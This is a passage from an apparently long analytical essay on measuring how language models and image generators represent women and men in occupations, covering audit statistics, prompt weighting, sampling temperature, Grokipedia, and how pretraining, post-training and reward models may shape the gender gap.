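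The paper's significance tests do not establish the direction of the gap either. They test whether α differs from zero, and an α of zero means 50 percent women at the median job. Matching the workforce would require an α of logit(0.36), or −0.58. In the ordinary regression, GPT-4's share of women at the median job is 47 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to 58 percent, so even its apparent excess of women is uncertain. The robust fit has standard errors nearly forty times smaller, probably because it treats every profile as separate evidence. Thousands of profiles make the share for one job very precise, but the audit covers only 41 jobs.

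Kazemi and colleagues list this audit among studies in which models overrepresent women, but later describe it as consistent with their own finding of a shift towards men. An auditor can prevent such confusion by publishing the model share and reference share for every job, so that readers can recalculate the summary.

### Results that lean towards men

Kazemi and colleagues' finding for scripts and other media is the main contrast to the female-leaning stories. A smaller text audit also leans towards men. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), women were the main characters in 172 (48 percent) of 360 stories about workers in nine jobs written by GPT-3.5, an older model behind ChatGPT.

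That result shows hardly any lean. With 360 stories, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. It also compares the stories with 50 percent, so it does little to measure their gap from the workforce in those nine jobs.

The same study compared stories generated from different countries. The share of women varied most for civil engineers, who were women in 6 of 10 stories generated in Germany and none of 10 in India. Because this is the largest difference among many comparisons of small groups, much of it may be due to chance. The pattern across jobs ran in largely the same direction in every region.

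Image generators give stronger evidence of a male lean. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four of them with American workforce figures for 20 jobs, using 100 images per job from each model. For some jobs done mostly by women, the generators showed mostly men. Women make up 74 percent of teachers in the workforce figures but only 17 percent in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They make up 92 percent of hair stylists in the workforce figures but only 31 percent in images from SDXL, a later version. These are among the five worst cases, but like the German Wikipedia pictures, they make female-dominated jobs look far less female than they are.

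*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* found a different pattern in images of 75 professions. In stereotypically male jobs, the images showed about 12 points more men than the American workforce and 8 points more than the global one. In stereotypically female jobs, the images did not differ from the workforce by a statistically significant amount. A line with a negative a and a b above 1 would produce this one-sided exaggeration, because the shift towards men from a adds to the stretching from b in male-dominated jobs and offsets it in female-dominated ones.

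The two image audits tested different generators and jobs, so both may be right. Neither contradicts the story audits, because a company can train its image generator and language model on different material.

### Why the text audits disagree

The contrast between the text audits is harder to explain because some of them tested similar models. Three of the audits differ in almost every part of their design.

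| | Chen and colleagues | van der Linden and colleagues | Kazemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Story openings | Profiles with set fields | Scripts and other media |
| Roles | 106 jobs | 41 jobs | 12 jobs, 10 household roles |
| Country in the prompt | None | United States | United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria |
| Language | English | English | English and four others |
| Source of the gender | Character's name | Gender field | Language model reading the whole text |
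| Main comparison | US workforce and ratings | US workforce | Same models' direct answers |
| Result | More women in all ten models | More women at the median job in three of four models | Fewer women than in direct answers |

The comparison in the second-last row may explain much of the apparent conflict. Suppose women make up 45 percent of the workers in a job, a model's direct answers imply 70 percent, and its scripts show 60 percent. The scripts are 10 percentage points closer to men than the direct answers are, but they still show 15 points more women than the workforce, so both findings could be true of the same model and job.

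That cannot be the whole explanation, because the shares of women also differ. In most of Chen and colleagues' models, women made up between 65 and somewhat over 80 percent of the characters. In Kazemi and colleagues' English-language media about Americans, they made up just under 49 percent. Both sets of outputs were in English, so the larger shifts in Hindi and Yoruba cannot explain this difference. The mix of roles might explain it, because one list has 106 jobs and the other has 12 jobs plus household tasks.

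Kazemi and colleagues attribute the contrast to the roles, to the nationality and language in the prompts, and to whether researchers infer gender from names or pronouns. Nationality alone is unlikely to explain it, because Van der Linden and colleagues also named a country, and three of their four models still showed a higher share of women than the workforce at the median job.

How unclear cases are counted probably matters less than it might seem. Chen and colleagues dropped neutral names, while Kazemi and colleagues scored media without a clear gender as halfway between a woman and a man. Scoring outputs as halfway pulls the average towards 50 percent, which can understate a female lean but cannot turn it into a male one.

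Asking for a full name may have a larger effect. Chen and colleagues' prompt required one, and full names usually imply a gender. A script can refer to "the doctor" throughout without indicating the character's gender. If a model tends to pick women's names when inventing names, the requirement would raise the share of women. None of the three studies tested this.

The type of text is another plausible cause. A model asked for a film script may follow the pattern of existing films, in which men hold most of the working roles. A story opening or a user profile draws on other kinds of writing. Lum and colleagues found weak correlations between results for bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises, so the format alone could plausibly change the result.

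An auditor could test these explanations by keeping the models, jobs and temperature fixed and changing one part of the prompt at a time. Half of the requests could ask for a story opening and half for a film script. Within each half, some could require a full name and some could name a country. Comparing every version with the same reference shares would show how each change affects a and b.

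## Why a language model has no fixed text to audit

Zagovora and colleagues could examine all 885 German Wikipedia articles they had matched to a job. A language model has no such fixed set of texts, because it writes each story only when someone requests it. For each occupation and prompt, it has some probability of making the worker a woman. An auditor therefore has to decide which stories to request before counting anything.

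### Weighting the prompts

Suppose people use n different prompts to ask a model about journalists. Let p₁ be the probability that the journalist is a woman when the model receives the first prompt, and let w₁ be that prompt's share of all such requests. With the same notation for the other prompts, and weights that add up to 1, the formula is

model share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

A prompt here means everything the model receives, including the user's words, earlier turns of the conversation, the company's standing instructions and any stored facts about the user.

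The same model's share of women can correctly be reported as above or below the reference share, depending on the weight given to each kind of request. Suppose a model makes 70 percent of journalists women in stories and 30 percent in film scripts. If users request four stories for every script, women are 62 percent of its journalists, which is 20.9 points above the American reference share of 41.1 percent. If they request four scripts for every story, women are 38 percent, or 3.1 points below the reference.

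Wikipedia publishes how often people open each page, so anyone can weight its articles by readership. Companies that run chatbots have similar records of requests, but outsiders mostly cannot see them, so auditors have to choose the weights themselves, often without saying so. A test with a single prompt, for example, gives that prompt a weight of 1. Gadhia and colleagues chose open-ended narratives because they resemble the way people use language models. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but it does not show what share of real requests they make up.

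If every prompt produces more than the reference share of 41.1 percent women, the gap is positive however the prompts are weighted, because a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest values. If some prompts fall below the reference share and others above it, auditors need usage data to determine whether the gap is positive or negative. They should therefore publish the share of women for each prompt as well as the average.

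Dropping stories that leave the worker's gender open can also accidentally change how much weight each prompt gets. If half of a prompt's stories leave gender open, that prompt contributes half as many stories to a pooled count as one whose stories all specify it. The auditor can avoid this by calculating the share for each prompt and then averaging the shares.

### How temperature changes the share

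Each probability in the formula also depends on the temperature. If a model has only two options and gives "woman" a probability of p at a temperature of 1, the probability at temperature T is

p(T) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

This is the earlier rule for converting scores, written with probabilities. If a model gives a 60 percent probability to a woman and 40 percent to a man, a temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers. Rescaling them to add up to 1 then makes the probability of a woman 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent.

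| Temperature | Women |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| Always the likelier option | 100% |

The model's lean is the same in every row. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of the genders that models associate with places, describes this effect in a DeepSeek chat model, where a low temperature widened the difference even when the probabilities for a man and a woman were nearly equal. Most of the other models in the study were not very sensitive to temperature. In OLMo 3's stories, women were more common at lower temperatures.

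With more than two options, a lower temperature can push the share the other way. Suppose a model determines the journalist's gender by picking a first name, and its options are four women's names at 15 percent each and one man's name at 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, 60 percent of the journalists are women, but the most likely name is a man's. The share of women falls to 36 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and to 3 percent at 0.2, and it reaches zero when the program always takes the most likely name.

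Averaging over prompts can also hide the effect of temperature. If one prompt gives 60 percent women and another gives 40 percent, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 69 and 31 percent, but the average stays at 50 percent.

The share of women in real stories may therefore change much less with temperature than the two-option formula suggests. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) used the Chinese model Qwen2.5 to write stories about workers in 60 occupations. Women were the main characters in 78.6 percent of the stories at a temperature of 1. When the model always chose the most likely word, the share rose only to 81.7 percent, because some prompts still led to a man. An auditor should measure the share at the temperature that users get, since a share calculated from another temperature could be very inaccurate.

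### Models that fill in blanks

Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. The program that runs such a model chooses which blanks to fill first and which words to put there. The researchers read the model's probability of a woman directly from the empty row and compared it with the stories the program then produced.

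For a story about a manager, the model LLaDA gave a 66 percent probability that the manager was a woman, but only 21 percent of its stories had a woman in the role. Temperature cannot explain the drop, because the researchers set it to 0.5, which would have raised the share to 79 percent under the two-option formula.

They found two causes for such departures. LLaDA's default program draws a word for every blank and keeps the draws with the highest probabilities, so it is more likely to discard a "she" where "he" is more probable. It also tends to fill in the most certain blanks first, and these early words make a man more likely by the time it reaches the first pronoun.

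The program's speed also affected the share of men. On prompts where LLaDA itself was about evenly split, the share was 55 percent when the program filled one blank per step and 80 percent when it filled four. A company could therefore change the share of men in its stories by making the program faster, without changing the model.

The researchers compared the stories with the model's own probabilities by fitting a line to the logits, much as an auditor would compare a model with the workforce. A slope of 1 would mean the stories followed those probabilities. The slope was 1.80 for LLaDA's default program and 1.04 for a program that drew the first pronoun before anything else. These findings apply only to diffusion models, but an auditor who tests one needs to report how the program fills the blanks.

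### One article and ten readers

If ten people read an encyclopedia article about journalists that names six women and four men, all ten see a profession that includes both. If ten other people each ask a chatbot for a story about one journalist, six might get a woman and four a man. An audit would report 60 percent women in both cases, but each chatbot user has read about only one woman or one man, with no sign that other people's stories were different.

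The totals would often differ too. If each story independently has a 60 percent chance of being about a woman, ten stories include exactly six women only about a quarter of the time. Users who ask for more stories will usually see both genders eventually, but about 9 percent will have seen only one gender after five stories.

Many models give users even less variety than this example. In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, the more common gender in the median job made up 100 percent of the profiles from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium, 99 percent of GPT-4's and 89 percent of Gemini 2.5's. It was not always the gender that is more common in the workforce. Women are 23 percent of American chefs, but they made up 59 to 100 percent of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model.

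In half of the German articles, at least 98 percent of the people named were men, so Wikipedia's readers often saw no mix of men and women either. The count for each article shows this, but a model's overall share of 60 percent does not show that each user saw only one journalist.

Whether this matters depends on how readers form their ideas about a job. The people in Kay and colleagues' image-search experiment saw many pictures at once, but someone who reads a single story can't learn a proportion from it. The story might influence them less than a page of pictures would, or it might influence them more because they spend several minutes with one character. An experiment could test this by giving one group an article that includes both women and men, and giving each person in another group a single story, with the same overall share of women in both groups.

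### Wording, history, users and versions

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on the output. When Gadhia and colleagues stated that a worker had been to university, the odds that OLMo 3 would make the worker a woman roughly doubled. That would raise a 60 percent share of women to about 75 percent. Che and colleagues added an instruction not to infer gender from the job, and about half of the stories then left the gender unstated. Van der Linden and colleagues used one fixed prompt for all their profiles and acknowledge that even a slight paraphrase might have changed the results.

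Earlier turns in a conversation can also change the probabilities, because a chatbot normally receives them together with the new request. Che and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that existing text affects what a model writes next. They had LLaDA begin stories in either the default order or a random order, then finish all of them in the same way. They used prompts on which the model was about evenly split. Men were the main characters in 69 percent of the stories that began in the default order and 49 percent of those that began in random order. The text already written caused the difference, although it was part of the same story rather than an earlier turn.

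Audits usually avoid variation caused by earlier answers in the same conversation. Van der Linden and colleagues sent each request separately so that the models could not balance one profile against another. This makes the profiles easier to compare, but it leaves out the case where a user asks for ten journalists in one conversation. The model might then alternate between women and men, or keep repeating the first gender.

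Personalisation means that two people can type the same words and still send the model different prompts. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, note that OpenAI announced in April 2025 that ChatGPT could use earlier information from a user, which may include the user's gender. To test how such facts affect salary advice, they asked four models what salary a job applicant in Denver should request. Each version of the prompt included one sentence about the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and they collected 30 answers from each model to each version.

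The advice differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between groups. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 such differences. But only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between women and men, so the total mostly reflects ethnicity and migrant status. The experiment shows that a stated fact about a user can change the advice they get, but it did not test whether a woman who asks for a story about a journalist is more likely to get a female journalist.

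Finally, companies replace their models. If outsiders can use a model only through a company's servers, the company can withdraw it entirely. Developers have already retired some of the versions that van der Linden and colleagues audited, so nobody outside those companies can repeat the test on them with a new prompt. A new version may behave quite differently. In Gadhia and colleagues' stories, the odds of a female character were about three times as high in the final version of OLMo 3 as in the base model. Outsiders can still run both because the developer has published them.

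### A corpus made by the auditor

An auditor can argue that repeated sampling solves this problem. If the auditor declares a set of prompts, fixes the model version and settings, and collects many outputs, anyone can count the workers in the resulting text by gender. Chen and colleagues collected 7,950 stories from each model in this way. Van der Linden and colleagues have published their generated profiles, so others can recount the women even where the model is no longer available.

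This reply is right about counting, because the collected outputs are as fixed as a saved Wikipedia article, and enough of them give a very precise estimate of the share of women for each prompt. If a prompt produces 60 percent women, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 75 stories and about 1 point with 10,000.

That precision applies only to the prompts in the set. If shares vary between prompts with a standard deviation of s, and the auditor draws n prompts at random and collects k stories from each, the standard error of the average is approximately

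√(s²/n + v/(nk)),

where v is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts. Suppose the average share is 60 percent and s is 15 points, which makes v about 0.22. An auditor who spends 10,000 stories on a single prompt has a standard error of about 15 points for requests in general. Spreading the same 10,000 stories over 100 prompts reduces it to about 1.6 points.

Having too few stories per condition causes a different problem. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) covers 50 occupations with 3,900 texts per model, but its baseline, without an assigned personality, has only one text for each combination of job, gender condition and language. This design can support averages over many jobs, but one text is not enough to estimate how likely a model is to produce a woman in a particular job.

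The formula also requires the prompts to be a random sample of real requests, and a list written by the auditor is not. Writing 100 more prompts makes the average more precise for prompts of that kind, but only usage records could make the prompts more like what users type.

The collected stories also differ from Wikipedia in their audience. Wikipedia's articles had readers before any researcher counted the names in them, but the stories in a model audit exist because the auditor requested them, and perhaps nobody else has read them. They are evidence of what a particular model version tends to produce under stated conditions. Measuring how many female journalists the public has encountered in chatbot stories would require the stories that users received.

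### Grokipedia, a model's text on fixed pages

A language model has no fixed text to audit when it writes a new response to each request, but its output can also be saved and shown to many readers. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. The company's language model, Grok, wrote or adapted the articles, and everyone who opens a page at a given moment sees the same text.

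The Wikipedia count can also be applied to Grokipedia. Within days of its launch, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 articles, 99.8 percent of the total, and published the collection. An auditor could select the articles on professions and count the women and men they name, without choosing a temperature or weighting prompts. However, Grokipedia is in English, so there are no German title forms to compare.

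Much of the count would measure Wikipedia a second time. Triedman and Mantzarlis report that 56 percent of the articles carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the originals. Articles without the notice differed more, but some also contained copied passages, including one with the same grammatical mistake as Wikipedia's version. An auditor should compare each article with the Wikipedia version from the same date and count the people Grok added or removed.

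*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the chance of a Wikipedia page having a counterpart on Grokipedia was 0.5 percent for pages with few views and 83 percent for those with the most. Articles on little-known trades were therefore probably missing from Grokipedia at launch, so a comparison should cover only the professions that have an article on both sites.

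Finding the people in an article may also be harder. Zagovora and colleagues partly relied on links to biographies, and Grokipedia has far fewer links than Wikipedia. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* and found 24 links per 1,000 words on Grokipedia and 357 on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure is about one link for every three words, so it probably includes links outside the main text, but the difference is still likely to be large. The auditor would have to rely more on software that recognises names.

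Names can mislead when the model confuses people. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) found 32 errors in the article about himself. A second article merged his life with that of a baseball coach of the same name. Both are men, so the mistake would not change a count by gender, but it would change a count of distinct people and the result of any check of whether the person named had done the job.

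Grokipedia's sourcing also differs from Wikipedia's. Yasseri and Mohammadi counted about 21 references per 1,000 words on Grokipedia and 35 on Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that sources Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable made up 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9 percent of Wikipedia's. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), the most heavily referenced articles are led by political biographies on Wikipedia and are almost all about places on Grokipedia.

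Grokipedia's editing process is less open to inspection than Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's editors change articles directly, whereas Grokipedia's users propose changes and a language model accepts or rejects them. Hadad and colleagues collected 13,116 proposals from the first month, with the model's feedback. Adair notes that the site shows readers' requests and whether they succeeded, but gives less information than Wikipedia about its editors and their changes. A researcher might learn who proposed adding a woman to an article on journalists, but would find it much harder to learn why the original text named mostly men, if it did, because xAI has not disclosed the training data or how the system retrieves its sources.

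A search found no audit of how Grokipedia's articles on professions present women and men. In published comparisons, Hadad and colleagues analysed the text of pages on politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) examined political leaning in 1,394 pairs of articles. Researchers could use the collection from October 2025 to count women and men on the site as it was at launch. Grokipedia stopped updating in spring 2026 and resumed in late September, so an audit of its current articles would need a new download.

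## Where the gap comes from when there is no author

Even a precise measurement of a gap doesn't show what caused it, and finding the cause is the second point at which the Wikipedia method fails for language models. Zagovora and colleagues could look for causes in published sources, naming rules, talk pages and the gender balance among editors. The table lists the closest substitutes available when auditing a language model.

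| On Wikipedia | For a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | Pretraining text | Nothing links a sentence in a story to a passage |
| Naming rules and talk-page agreements | Developers' guidelines and standing instructions | They may not mention gender, and outsiders may not see them |
| Editors | People and programs that wrote or rated the post-training examples | They never saw the story |
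| Edit history | Saved versions from between training steps | They show changes in the whole model, not in one text |

A common explanation for gaps is that men hold most of the jobs in the text a model learns from, so men should hold most of the jobs in its stories. Many recent models write female-leaning stories, which makes this doubtful. Two groups of researchers have tested this explanation on models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data anyone can search.

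### Gender words in the pretraining text

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3. They also studied Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens from which OLMo 7B's pretraining text was drawn. For each of 220 jobs, they sampled 100,000 documents and looked for sentences containing both the job title and a gendered word, such as "she", "husband" or "woman". They discarded texts that had words for both genders or for neither.

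Only 28 of the 220 jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent. For most jobs, women's share in Dolma was below their share of the American workforce.

The researchers then had the base model continue fragments such as "The [job] works" and classified the results with the same word lists. They gave two post-trained versions similar prompts phrased as questions. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had direct preference optimization.

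| Text | Women's share compared with Dolma | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 25 points |
| Base model | −8.5 points | 35 points |
| After fine-tuning | +10.5 points | 21 points |
| After preference training | +27.1 points | 25 points |

The sizes are approximate. The paper also gives the changes for 22 groups of jobs, and their simple averages are about −7, +13 and +33 points.

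The base model's shares of women correlated strongly with those in its training text, Dolma, but were mostly lower, so the model exaggerated the shortage of women. The conference version, *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2026), reports that this happened regardless of the type of prompt and the sampling settings.

Post-training then reversed the direction. In architecture and engineering, women made up about 19 percent of the gendered texts in Dolma, 12 percent of those from the base model and 70 percent of those from the final version. The manual trades stayed the most male, with women making up about a quarter of the final version's gendered texts in construction.

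Thaler and colleagues say post-training partly alleviates the bias. That description fits the fine-tuned version better than the final one, in which women were the majority in most jobs. The team did not analyse the post-training data, so the experiment cannot show what caused the reversal, though part of it may come from the switch from fragments to questions.

### Why counts of gender words mislead

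Comparing Dolma with the outputs in this way assumes that sentences with gender words are typical of all sentences about a job. Writers often leave gender out, and how often varies by job.

*Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* measured how often writers put "male" or "female" before 37 job titles. On Reddit, they used both words more often for jobs with more women, with an overall correlation of 0.49. The correlations for pointing out the unusual gender, as in "female carpenter", were close to zero, although the researchers had expected writers to do this. In Wikipedia, the tendency to mention gender more for jobs with more women was very weak, so it depends on the kind of text.

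A count of gender words captures a larger part of what people write about nurses than of what they write about carpenters. It distorts the share of women in a job when writers state gender more often for women than for men in that job. The difference between jobs need not distort that share on its own.

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined captions from the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The captions included the gender of 68 percent of the female mechanics and 30 percent of the male ones.

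Suppose 1,000 captions describe 100 female and 900 male mechanics. At those rates, 68 captions about women and 270 about men state the gender, so women make up 20 percent of the captions with gender words. Among the other 662 captions, women make up 5 percent. A prompt for "a photo of a mechanic" resembles these captions. A model that learned the captions perfectly could show 5 percent women, and an auditor who counted gender words would conclude that the model had cut women's share from 20 percent to 5.

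Seshadri and colleagues estimated how much this matters across 62 jobs. In their first comparison, the generated images were on average 12.6 points further from an even gender split than the training images. The difference fell to 8.7 points when they left out captions with gender words, and to 4.4 when they also kept only the captions worded most like their prompts. About two thirds of the apparent exaggeration had come from differences between the captions and the prompts.

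The same problem could account for part of the 8.5-point drop between Dolma and the base model. The problem may be smaller there, because the word lists for Dolma include pronouns, which writers use even when they are not drawing attention to gender. Dolma has no pictures to reveal the gender of an unmarked worker, but a researcher could instead count only passages that introduce a worker by job title and reveal the gender later, since those are the passages that teach a model how to continue "The mechanic works".

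### Four stages of OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues compared the base version of OLMo 3, in its 7-billion-weight size, with the versions after each of the three post-training steps. They collected 9,600 stories across 15 jobs from prompts that left the worker's gender open. A separate language model labelled the main character's gender. Its labels were correct for 90.5 percent of a second set of stories, whose prompts stated the gender.

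The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how each step changed the odds that a worker was female, holding job, education and temperature constant. The last two columns of the table convert their odds ratios into shares for two imaginary jobs.

| Version | Odds compared with base | 95% confidence interval | Job with 20% women in base | Job with 50% women in base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
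| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 37% | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 41% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 44% | 76% |

The three post-trained versions clearly differ from the base model, but the steady rise from one post-trained version to the next is less certain because their intervals overlap so much. Some of the jump from the base model may also come from the prompt, which was worded differently for that model. The post-trained versions shared a prompt, so its wording cannot explain the differences among them.

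The regression gives each step a single multiplier for all jobs. In terms of the line fitted to logits, it estimates a change in the intercept a and holds the slope b fixed, so it does not test whether a step exaggerated the differences between jobs. Those differences were large. The odds of a female worker were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists.

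The female lean was present before post-training. OLMo 3's base model showed a higher share of women than the American workforce in nearly all of the 84 jobs from which the researchers chose their 15. But the base model that Thaler and colleagues tested showed a lower share than the workforce in most jobs.

Differences in either training or testing could explain why the two base models lean in opposite directions. The developer changed the training between the two models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that even the base model goes through three stages: pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. The tests also differed. One team used short fragments, while the other asked for a narrative with details such as name and gender.

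Post-training, which put more women into stories, also made stories about men more varied, with a smaller effect on stories about women. Gadhia and colleagues compared stories with a stated gender, measuring how much those about the same kind of person differed in content. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men. Each post-trained version wrote more varied stories about men than the base model did, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after fine-tuning and not statistically significant in the two later versions. After post-training, combining these estimates puts stories about women at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less varied than stories about men.

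### What the fine-tuning data explain

Gadhia and colleagues also checked whether OLMo 3's fine-tuning data skew female. They counted 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, a surplus of 7.7 percent. A model that copied this ratio would make about 52 percent of its characters women. They also used a program to label the gender of workers mentioned in the data, and for most jobs the mentions were mostly male. They concluded that neither result explains why the odds more than doubled.

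This rules out the simplest explanation, that the fine-tuned model writes about more women because female words or female workers dominate the examples. The fine-tuning data could still be the cause, for two reasons.

First, the program labelled jobs only in the users' messages, whereas fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the responses. If a user asks for a story about an engineer and the example response is about a woman named Elena, the user's message contains no gender to label, but the example still teaches the model to write about a woman.

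The second is that the word count covers all 2.1 million examples, of which stories may be a small part, so a strong lean in the stories could barely show in the total. Suppose a tenth of the gendered words occur in stories and 70 percent of those are female. If the rest were evenly split, 52 percent of all gendered words would be female, almost exactly what the researchers found.

A lean toward women could have come from other models. Developers often have existing models write example responses, and all ten recent models tested by Chen and colleagues put a larger share of women in their stories than the workforce has. Counting the women and men in OLMo 3's example stories would show whether they lean the same way. A stronger test would be to swap the characters' genders in those stories, repeat the fine-tuning and generate new stories. If the share of women fell sharply, the examples would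 be a cause.

The data audit did not cover the two later steps. The last step rewards only checkable answers, so any effect it has on the gender of characters is probably a side effect.

### Reward models in place of editors

Many developers also train a reward model, a program that scores possible responses based on people's preferences. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model is perhaps the nearest equivalent to an editor who accepts or rejects changes, although it scores responses during training, not the finished story.

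Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested whether reward models favour one gender. They used 240 pairs of sentences about workers and other people, identical except that one used male words and the other female words. Of 16 reward models, six favoured the male version, four favoured the female version and six showed no clear preference. Skywork-8B scored the female version higher in only 27 percent of pairs, and Eurus-RM-7B did so in 65 percent.

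A second test compared how reward models scored a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text. On items about gender, 12 of the 16 models scored the stereotypical continuation significantly higher, and none scored the anti-stereotypical one significantly higher.

Given these results, a preference for women shared by all reward models is unlikely to explain why stories from several companies' models lean female. A shared preference for stereotypes could help explain why the jobs keep their conventional order, but this is a guess, because Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored fixed sentences and did not train any language models with the scores. The scores also depended on wording. Skywork-8B scored the female version higher in 27 percent of pairs, and in 39 percent when the researchers added an explicit instruction to the prompt.

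A third model family also shifted towards women. *SPAGBias* found that the base version of Llama 3 associated every kind of public space with men, while the instruction-tuned version associated some of them with women. The shift therefore isn't limited to the OLMo models, though a test about places is weak evidence of how large the shift is for jobs.

### Tracing a story back to its training text

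Training data attribution, a partial replacement for Wikipedia's footnotes, tries to estimate which training examples made an output more likely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a method for open-ended text that adjusts one copy of the model to make the output more probable and another to make it less probable. The method then looks for the training examples that the two copies predict most differently.

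The result is an estimate, and another method may give a different one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that a single type of method may give an incomplete view of influence. It also warns that someone could pick a method because it supports the claim they want to make.

A researcher can check an estimate by retraining the model on changed data and seeing whether the output changes, but this takes a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, such checks took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or almost eight months on a single GPU.

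Attribution also cannot fully explain why a particular journalist is called Maria, because the program drew the name at random from several possible ones. An auditor should instead ask which examples raise the probability of "she" relative to "he" after the same opening, and repeat this for many openings.

### Associations that remain inside a model

A model's outputs can be even across groups while its internal calculations differ by group. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied three small open models. They recorded each model's internal numbers as it processed sentences from self-described experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and from beginners. They then subtracted the average for beginners from the average for experts to get a direction that represents expertise. A new text's expertise score is how far it lies along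 that direction.

The direction affects what the models do. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, recommended hiring a job applicant 50 percent of the time. When the researchers added the direction to the model's calculations, that rate rose to 75 percent, and when they subtracted it, the rate fell to 25 percent.

They then gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job, changing the names to indicate different genders and ethnic groups. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but the internal scores did. The evidence on gender alone is weaker. In a separate test with professional questions, the paper's text lists gender among the attributes that affected the scores, while a figure caption reports no significant differences by gender or race.

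The experiment concerns how models represent a real person's competence, so it does not explain why a model makes an invented worker a woman or a man. But it does show why an auditor should be careful when post-training brings a model's share of women close to the reference share. The older association may still be there, and a different prompt or further training might make it show in the outputs again.

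### Editing, retraining and prompting

Corrections to a language model are less precise than edits to Wikipedia, where adding a woman to an article changes only that article and anyone who disagrees can undo the edit.

Thaler and colleagues recommend correcting the pretraining data, but their results suggest that this would not be enough. Post-training raised the share of women by about 36 points, four times the difference between Dolma and the base model. If a developer balanced the pretraining text but left post-training unchanged, the final model might overrepresent women even more.

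Retraining can also improve the figures for one job and worsen them for another. OLMo 3's female lean does not extend to the most male-dominated jobs, so a general push towards men would bring its figures for engineers closer to the workforce and move those for carpenters further away. A developer who retrains a model should therefore check the figures for every job after the last training step.

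Prompting is the easiest remedy because it leaves the model unchanged. Gorti, Chadha and Gaur (2024), in *Unboxing Occupational Bias*, report that prompting with 32 examples based on American labour data reduced bias by 65 percent on average. Their tables imply a larger drop, from an average score of 0.76 to 0.12 across eight models.

However, the examples printed in the paper are sentences such as "My neighbor works as a farmer", with no workforce percentages. The test asked which job would suit, for instance, a white Jewish woman, and the correct answer was "cannot determine". A model that always gives this answer gets a perfect score of zero, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did without any examples. The score therefore measures whether a model declines to guess a job from someone's identity, not whether the share of women in the model's stories would move closer to their share of the workforce.

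Supplying real percentages can also fail. If a prompt states that 41.1 percent of American journalists are women and asks for a story about one journalist, a model that always picks the more common gender would write only about men. Kazemi and colleagues' instruction to match actual demographics, given without figures, did not reliably help either.

Choosing the gender outside the model is more dependable. Before each request, a program could draw a random number and ask for a woman in 41.1 percent of cases. The share of women would then match the reference over many stories, provided the model follows the instruction. The stories about women would still be less varied than those about men, since Gadhia and colleagues found that difference in stories with a stated gender.

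### What outsiders cannot trace in closed models

Researchers have not found why OLMo 3 leans female, even with access to its training data and intermediate versions. The model is small, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

Companies that sell access to closed models usually publish none of this material. If 80 percent of the journalists in such a model's stories are women, an outside auditor cannot tell whether the cause is the pretraining text, example stories written by another model, human ratings or a standing instruction to vary the characters. The auditor also cannot use attribution methods or measure the model's internal calculations, because both require the model's weights.

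An outsider can still narrow down the possibilities. Many companies let programmers send requests to a model without the chatbot's standing instructions. Suppose the same model version, with the same prompts and temperature, produces 60 percent women this way and 80 percent in the chatbot. The difference probably comes from the instructions or another part of the chatbot. Comparing successive versions of a model can show when a gap appeared, but not which training step produced it. The company could identify the step without releasing its training data by publishing the share of women in the model's outputs for each job after every step.

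## When a difference from the workforce is a fault

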